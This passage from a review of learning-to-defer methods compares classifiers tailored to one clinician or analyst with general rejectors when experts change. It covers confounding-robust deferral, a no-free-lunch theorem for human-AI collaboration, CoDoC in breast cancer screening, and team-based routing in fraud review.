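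These methods limit its influence with a number Λ of at least 1. Write e(x) for the share of patients with record x who received the treatment, and e(x, u) for the share among those who also have hidden factor u. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

If half of the patients with a given record received the treatment and Λ is 2, a patient's chance of receiving it could have been anywhere between a third and two thirds, depending on the hidden factor. A larger Λ gives a wider range of possible outcomes for each treatment.

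In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (2025), Gao and Yin consider a system that either picks a treatment or defers to the doctor, who may know something the records leave out. They choose the policy that does best under the least favourable hidden factor that Λ allows.

Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), estimate a lower limit Y⁻ and an upper limit Y⁺ for a patient's expected outcome under each of two treatments. They charge the system for choosing treatment a by

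cost of a = Y⁺(other treatment) − Y⁻(a)

which is the largest possible regret from choosing a, the same quantity that appears in Manski's fraction. The cost of deferring compares the outcome the doctor actually obtained with a limit for the treatment the doctor did not choose. The designer can use the lower limit, which leads to more deferral, or the upper one, which leads to less. Training then uses the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss, with these costs in place of right and wrong answers.

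In Ghoummaid and Shalit's test on artificial data, their method improved on the doctors' own choices at every assumed value of Λ, whereas Gao and Yin's did so only when the assumed value was near the true one. A second test used records of premature infants with simulated outcomes. The simulated expert was perfect for the 59% of infants whose mothers had worked during pregnancy. The system and expert together did best when the system deferred about 60% of cases, so it had apparently found where this expert was strong.

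In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Ghoummaid and Shalit's deferral cost depends on single observed outcomes, which are noisy, and that Gao and Yin's method can give a few rare patients enormous weight. They instead make the probability of deferral depend on how much the two treatments' ranges overlap, and report better results on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

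A hospital that set Λ high to be careful would depend more heavily on whoever was on duty. When Ghoummaid and Shalit raise Λ far enough, their system converges on the expert's own decisions, because the expert is the safe choice when the model is in doubt. But the change in accuracy after the expert is replaced is proportional to the deferral rate. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method can't directly accommodate a different expert, since nobody knows what outcomes that expert's choices would have produced. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the expert who takes the deferred cases is the one who made the past decisions.

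Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, also trust the human on unfamiliar cases. They detect cases unlike the training data and route them to people, reasoning that people adapt to novelty better than models do. They note that a distributionally robust objective could be added to their method, but it would protect against changes in the cases, not in the people. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, defend the rejector against inputs that an attacker has altered to misdirect cases, but the experts in their setting also stay the same.

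### No guarantee without knowledge of the pair

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that relying on each party's own confidence instead of an uncertainty set can't give even a very weak guarantee.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more calibrated agents, each of which estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. An agent working alone answers yes when its estimate is above one half. A collaboration strategy is any fixed, deterministic function that turns the agents' estimates into a yes or a no, and it can't depend on how those estimates relate to each other or to the truth. Accuracy is the share of right answers. They call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent for every possible set of calibrated agents and every possible population of cases.

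Under one theorem, every reliable strategy always follows the same agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain. Any other rule that switches between two agents will do worse than both for some calibrated pair.

A small invented example shows how. A classifier and a radiologist each give a probability of "abnormal" for 100 films:

| Films | Classifier's probability | Radiologist's probability | Truly abnormal |
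|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 45 |
| 45 | 30% | 30% | 15 |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | 90% | 0 |

The classifier and the radiologist are both calibrated. Each gives 50 films a 90% chance of being abnormal, of which 45 are, and the other 50 a 30% chance, of which 15 are. Working alone, each is right on 80 films. Suppose the system defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%. It keeps the 50 films the classifier rated at 90% and gets 45 right. It defers the other 50, and the radiologist gets 30 right. The team scores 75%, five points below either alone. Following whichever is more confident also gives 75%, and so does averaging the two probabilities.

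The problem is in the last two rows, where the parties disagree. Each party's 90% is correct on average over all the films to which it gives 90%, but not over those to which the other party gives 30%. Calibration describes each party separately and doesn't determine how their errors are related. The proof uses the same idea. For each agent that a strategy sometimes overrules, it constructs a population in which overruling that agent is a mistake and the strategy does no better than any other agent. It then combines these populations into one where the strategy does worse than every agent.

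Complete certainty is an exception because no further information can make a calibrated prediction of 100% wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors. The exception doesn't cover near-certainty, so a classifier that reports normal films at 99% confidence would not qualify.

The theorem's assumptions limit it to questions with two answers and to deterministic rules, so it doesn't apply directly to a rule that defers 60% of some films at random. It also doesn't rule out strategies that use data on how the parties behave together, which Peng and colleagues give as the reason that learning to defer can work. In the example, the radiologist's record would show correct answers on only 60% of the deferred films, where the classifier would be right on 70%. A rejector fitted to that record would leave all those films to the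 classifier and reach 80% accuracy.

When an expert is replaced, the record describes someone who has left, so it can no longer guide deferral. An uncertainty set replaces some of that lost knowledge with an assumption. If the hospital can vouch that any radiologist it employs is right on at least 85% of some kind of film, and the classifier is right on 80%, deferring those films is safe whichever radiologist reads them. If it can't vouch for any minimum accuracy, the lower limit l is zero and the worst-case rule always follows the classifier.

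## When tailoring is worth its fragility

Tailoring pays when the intended expert handles a large enough share of the cases. Suppose a tailored system is g points more accurate than some alternative with the intended expert, and l points less accurate with a replacement. If replacements are on duty for a share q of all cases, the tailored system's average lead is

(1 − q) · g − q · l

This is positive as long as

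q < g / (g + l)

In the running example, the jointly trained system scores 92% with Expert 1 and 87% with Expert 2 if the hospital doesn't retrain it. How often Expert 1 can be absent before the system stops being worth using depends on what the hospital would use instead.

| Alternative | With Expert 1 | With Expert 2 | g | l | Tailoring pays while replacements meet less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
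| Confidence threshold, same deferral rate | 86% | 90% | 6 | 3 | 67% of cases |
| Average-expert rule, twice the deferral rate | 89% | 88% | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| General classifier, rejector refitted for each expert | 90% | 90% | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| The same, with the tailored system's rejector refitted too | 90% | 90% | 2 | 2 | 50% |

If Expert 1 is on duty for four films in five, the hospital should choose the tailored system over both a confidence threshold and a general classifier with refitted rejectors. If the two experts split the films evenly, the frozen tailored system still beats the threshold but loses to the general classifier.

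The refitted rejectors in the table use each expert's exact accuracy, which a real hospital has to estimate. With rejectors fitted to 60 readings per expert, the general classifier's team scores about 89.3%, and the 40% limit rises to about 55%.

Real values of g may be smaller than 2 points. On the nine tasks with human answers in the 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, the newer joint loss ranged from 0.7 points worse than two-stage training to 1.2 points better, and averaged 0.3 points better. With a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 3, the limit is 9%. The benchmark probably understates the possible gain from using one person's record, because several of its tasks mixed annotators.

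A gain this small is also hard to measure. If two systems disagree on a tenth of films, a test on 1,000 films gives their difference in accuracy with a standard error of about one point. A measured gain of 2 points could easily be 1 or 3, so with a loss of 3 points the limit could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for treatments by testing whether historical data support the claim that a personalised policy will beat the best single one. Personalising can do worse in practice, though not in theory, because the designer has to estimate both policies from limited data.

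### Staff turnover and the cost of labels

The same rule applies when experts leave for good. Suppose the hospital retrains the system for each successor, and n films arrive before the new version is ready. The frozen system handles those n films. If the successor stays for N films in all, the frozen share is n/N, and tailoring pays when

N > n · (1 + l/g)

With g = 2 and l = 3, the successor has to stay for more than 2.5n films, but 1.5n is enough against a confidence threshold.

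Suppose 1,000 films arrive each week, and the successor reads one old film for training for each new one. If retraining takes 2,000 readings, the successor has to stay for more than five weeks for it to be worthwhile. But 2,000 may be far too few. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* estimated that a roster method needed 11,407 answers per expert on CIFAR-10, and at that number the successor has to stay for more than half a year.

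Collecting the answers during normal work takes much longer. The system defers a fifth of the films, so 11,407 answers take 57 weeks, and the successor has to stay for nearly three years. Those answers would also cover only type B films.

Extra readings also cost expert time. Let c be the cost of one reading, with a mistake costing 1, and let m be the number of readings. With g now written as a fraction of cases, the condition becomes

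N > n · (1 + l/g) + m · c/g

If c is 0.05 and g is 0.02, each training reading adds 2.5 films to the successor's minimum stay. With one reading per arriving film, the minimum stay doubles from 2.5n to 5n films. The hospital bears this burden again whenever an expert leaves, and the burden is greater if the films don't already have reliable diagnoses. Fitting a rejector to 60 readings adds very little burden by comparison.

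A hospital can avoid most of the loss during the wait by running the general classifier, with a rejector fitted to the successor, until the new tailored system is ready. Then l is close to zero, and the minimum stay falls from 5n to 3.5n.

A system that learns while in use needs no separate retraining step. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the system updates after every case, using only whether the answer it acted on was right. The guaranteed upper bound on its total shortfall against the best fixed linear rule grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases, so the bound per case halves only when T grows eightfold. The system must also pick an option at random on a small share of cases, to learn about choices it would otherwise never make. Some of those random picks would be diagnoses, and hospitals would not want them in reports.

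### How different the replacement is

The calculation so far assumes that every replacement is as different from Expert 1 as Expert 2 is. Suppose instead that a newcomer's accuracy is 40% of the way from Expert 1's to Expert 2's, which is 85% on type B films and 73% on type C films. The frozen tailored system then scores 90%, and the general classifier with a perfectly refitted rejector scores 88.6%. Tailoring to Expert 1 is better even when this newcomer reads every deferred film. The frozen system scores higher for any newcomer up to two thirds of the way to Expert 2.

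Tailoring may gain nothing even when people differ greatly. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) illustrates this with two imagined experiments that compare treatments A and B. In the first, B is better for people on low incomes and A for people on high incomes, so choosing by income beats giving everyone the same treatment. In the second, income still affects how well B works, but B is better for everyone, so personalising gains nothing. Similarly, a film that every radiologist reads better than the classifier should go to the radiologist, whoever is on duty.

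Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, found a similar pattern when software only advises a person. Their tool, Modiste, starts with no record of the person and learns from each answer which form of support suits which kind of question. In simulations, personal policies beat a policy chosen by majority vote across ten people only for some profiles of expertise. Where personalising brought no benefit, Modiste matched the best single form of support. In a test with 80 real users, personal policies helped when users benefited from support on some questions but not others.

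A rejector that learns from individual cases has an advantage when an expert's accuracy varies within a class. The training-free rule in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases of a class. A learned rejector can use finer distinctions, such as the dialect of a post that may be hate speech.

### Who is on duty, and which result matters

If the software has no information about who is on duty, the hospital can't refit anything when the radiologist changes. The alternatives to tailoring are then a confidence threshold and the average-expert rule. Tailoring is the better choice until replacements handle 67% or 75% of cases, depending on the alternative.

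Telling the software who is on duty lets the hospital refit the rejector, which strengthens the case for the general classifier. It also removes the main risk of tailoring, because the hospital can run the tailored system on Expert 1's shifts and the general classifier with a refitted rejector on everyone else's. Accuracy is then 92% with Expert 1 and 90% with Expert 2, so tailoring never lowers it. The hospital still has to pay for Expert 1's labels and for maintaining and auditing two systems, and someone may forget to switch between them.

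The break-even rule gives equal weight to a point lost with a replacement and a point gained with Expert 1. A hospital that considers losses w times as important as gains should use g/(g + w·l) instead. With g = 2, l = 3 and w = 2, the limit falls from 40% to 25%.

Judging each system by its lowest score with any expert is stricter, but it doesn't always count against tailoring. The frozen tailored system's lower score is 87%, below the refitted rejectors' 90% but above the confidence threshold's 86% with Expert 1. A hospital may also care most about one kind of film. If type B includes a dangerous finding, the frozen system's extra errors on those films with Expert 2 may be reason enough to reject it, whatever its average score.

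### One specialist or a rota of forty

Tailoring can be worthwhile for a clinic that has sent its difficult films to the same specialist for ten years, even if the specialist is away for about a tenth of the year. With the figures above, tailoring gains 2 points on 90% of films and loses 3 points on the rest, an average lead of 1.5 points over refitted rejectors. If the clinic switches to the general system during absences, the lead rises to 1.8 points. Ten years of cases are enough to justify collecting thousands of training readings.

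By contrast, in a hospital where forty radiologists share the films equally, a system tailored to one of them would be paired with a different radiologist on 97.5% of films. If the other 39 were all like Expert 2, it would trail refitted rejectors by 2.9 points on average. The hospital could instead build a tailored system for each radiologist, but each system would then handle only 25 of the 1,000 weekly films. If retraining takes 2,000 films, the minimum stay of 5,000 films would take each radiologist 200 weeks, or nearly four years, compared with five weeks for a sole specialist.

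Training one system on all forty records brings back the flattened scores that come from training with many experts. Learning in service is also affected by the number of experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* gives an upper limit on the shortfall that grows with the number of possible answers plus experts, raised to the power 1.5. For a system that reports "normal" or "abnormal", going from one radiologist to forty makes that limit about 50 times larger, though the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

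A large rota provides plenty of data about the average radiologist. Researchers can test methods on teams of this size using *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud detection dataset with decisions from 50 simulated analysts.

### Keeping the classifier general

Most practical compromises leave the classifier untouched and put everything specific to the experts into a small add-on. The simplest is the arrangement compared above, a general classifier with a small rejector for each expert. Its classifier needs no retraining when an expert leaves.

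Leitão and colleagues identify a drawback of joint training that accuracy figures don't show. Fraud analysts often see the model's score while they review a purchase. A jointly trained classifier specialises in the purchases it doesn't send to them, so its score is useless for the ones they review.

The case for joint training is strongest when the classifier has to be small, the expert's strengths are sharply defined and stable, and expert time is scarce.

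### Tuning to a workforce

A designer can also fit the rejector to a group of clinicians, so that it depends on what they have in common. The best-known example is CoDoC, introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC works with a diagnostic product that the hospital can't modify, using only the product's confidence score. For each score, it estimates from past cases whether the clinicians or the product did better, weighing sensitivity against specificity as the hospital chooses. It smooths these estimates so that small samples don't produce an erratic rule, then defers to the clinicians wherever they have the advantage.

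CoDoC was tested on data from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer. The usual process in Britain has two readers, and an arbitrator if needed. When CoDoC deferred to that process, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, with no fewer cancers found. Google DeepMind (2023) reported 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the paper, 96.1% before and 96.9% after, imply a fall closer to 20%.

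Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on readers whose opinions had not been used in the tuning. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4% in sensitivity and 0.9% in specificity. This is the most direct evidence from real clinicians that a rule tuned to a workforce survives a change of reader. But the study compared each reader with and without CoDoC, so it doesn't show how much better a rule tailored to that reader would have been. All the readers worked in the same national programme, and the 414 cancers were spread among them, so the gain in sensitivity for any one reader is uncertain. The study also used only past records, so CoDoC wasn't tested in patient care.

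Tuning to a workforce takes little data. At an American site whose patients were not in the diagnostic product's training data, 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to outperform both the product and the clinicians.

The tests on tuberculosis screening in Dhaka show when a deferral rule based only on the product's score isn't worth having. CoDoC improved three of five commercial products. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that CoDoC made no difference. To find out whether their method was at fault, Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule use up to ten separate ranges of the score and fitted it to the test data. Even then it barely improved on the products alone. A hospital can run the same check before it pays for any labels, though the check can't rule out gains from a rejector that looks at the image.

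Local tuning helps only while the classifier still works. At the American site, the diagnostic product had become less accurate but was still useful. The classifiers in Wundram and Baumgartner's later test were close to guessing on images from a new camera. When a classifier is that weak, a retuned confidence rule can only send nearly every case to the experts.

### A shared model of the team

In fraud review, unlike the clinic with one specialist, many analysts work in shifts, each with a limit on how many alerts they can review. Alves and colleagues argue that joint training doesn't suit this setting because it leaves the system "highly susceptible to changes in human availability". They train the classifier separately and then fit a single model that predicts whether a given analyst will be right on a given alert. This model takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it learns from the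 whole team's records and can still treat individuals differently.

A solver then divides each batch of alerts among the analysts and the classifier to get as many right as possible within everyone's limit. The limits are used only at this step, so if an analyst is off sick, whoever manages the rota sets that person's limit to zero without retraining anything.

Alves and colleagues tested this with nine simulated analysts, each with about 2,900 past decisions and no overlap between them. The comparison was with a separate model for each analyst. In a typical setting, where a false alarm costs about a seventeenth as much as a missed fraud, the average cost per 100 alerts was:

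| Method | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Classifier decides everything | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Separate model for each analyst | 3.63 |
| Shared model of the team | 3.40 |

Across six settings, the shared model's cost was 6% to 15% lower than that of separate models, and the difference was clear in five. Pooling probably helps because one person's rare errors are hard to learn even from 2,900 decisions. In the setting above, only about 330 of each analyst's alerts were frauds.

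The experiment required the classifier and the nine analysts each to take a tenth of the alerts, so people decided 90% of them and the result is mainly about choosing among people. Where false alarms carried the smallest penalty, both kinds of model ranked the analysts' chances of being right worse than random guessing. The same nine analysts appeared in training and testing. The shared model needs some past decisions from a new analyst before it can treat that person as an individual.

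Routing by skill gives the best analysts the hardest alerts, so their measured accuracy falls. This matters if managers use that accuracy to evaluate them. Alves and colleagues suggest sometimes giving every analyst randomly chosen cases. Those cases would also supply unbiased data for retraining.

### Switching policies when uncertainty rises

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single deferral rule is robust when conditions change, and that a system should switch between rules according to its uncertainty. One of the paper's two methods estimates how similar each new case is to the training data. A learned rejector decides who handles familiar cases, and unfamiliar cases go straight to a person.

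Pearson's (2024) master's thesis of the same title has the detailed results. Pearson added random noise to 20% of the test cases in a fraud task and compared the policies with five simulated analysts at a deferral rate of 40%. The table gives the average cost per 100 cases, with margins of error between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Noise in the altered cases | Learned deferral only | Confidence-based rejection only | Switching |
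|---|---|---|---|
| In categories only | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.81 |
| Low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.25 |
| High | 5.89 | 5.75 | 4.83 |

Over a larger set of tests, learned deferral beat confidence-based rejection in 94% of the scenarios with little noise and a high deferral rate. With medium or high noise, confidence-based rejection did better 78% of the time. The advantage of learning about the experts reversed as conditions moved away from those in training. The simulated analysts were more accurate than the classifier on average, so sending them unfamiliar cases was a good policy from the start.

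Pearson's tests changed the cases and kept the analysts. To guard against a change of staff, a hospital can switch to the general system the day the rota shows a new radiologist. This is safer than using the rejector's uncertainty about the expert as the trigger. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* offers a possible measure of that uncertainty, since its rejector can return both "defer" and "keep" when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. A hospital could use a confidence threshold for those cases. But conformal prediction is reliable only when new data resemble the calibration data. A rejector calibrated on Expert 1's readings would go on deferring type B films after Expert 2 arrived, with no added uncertainty.
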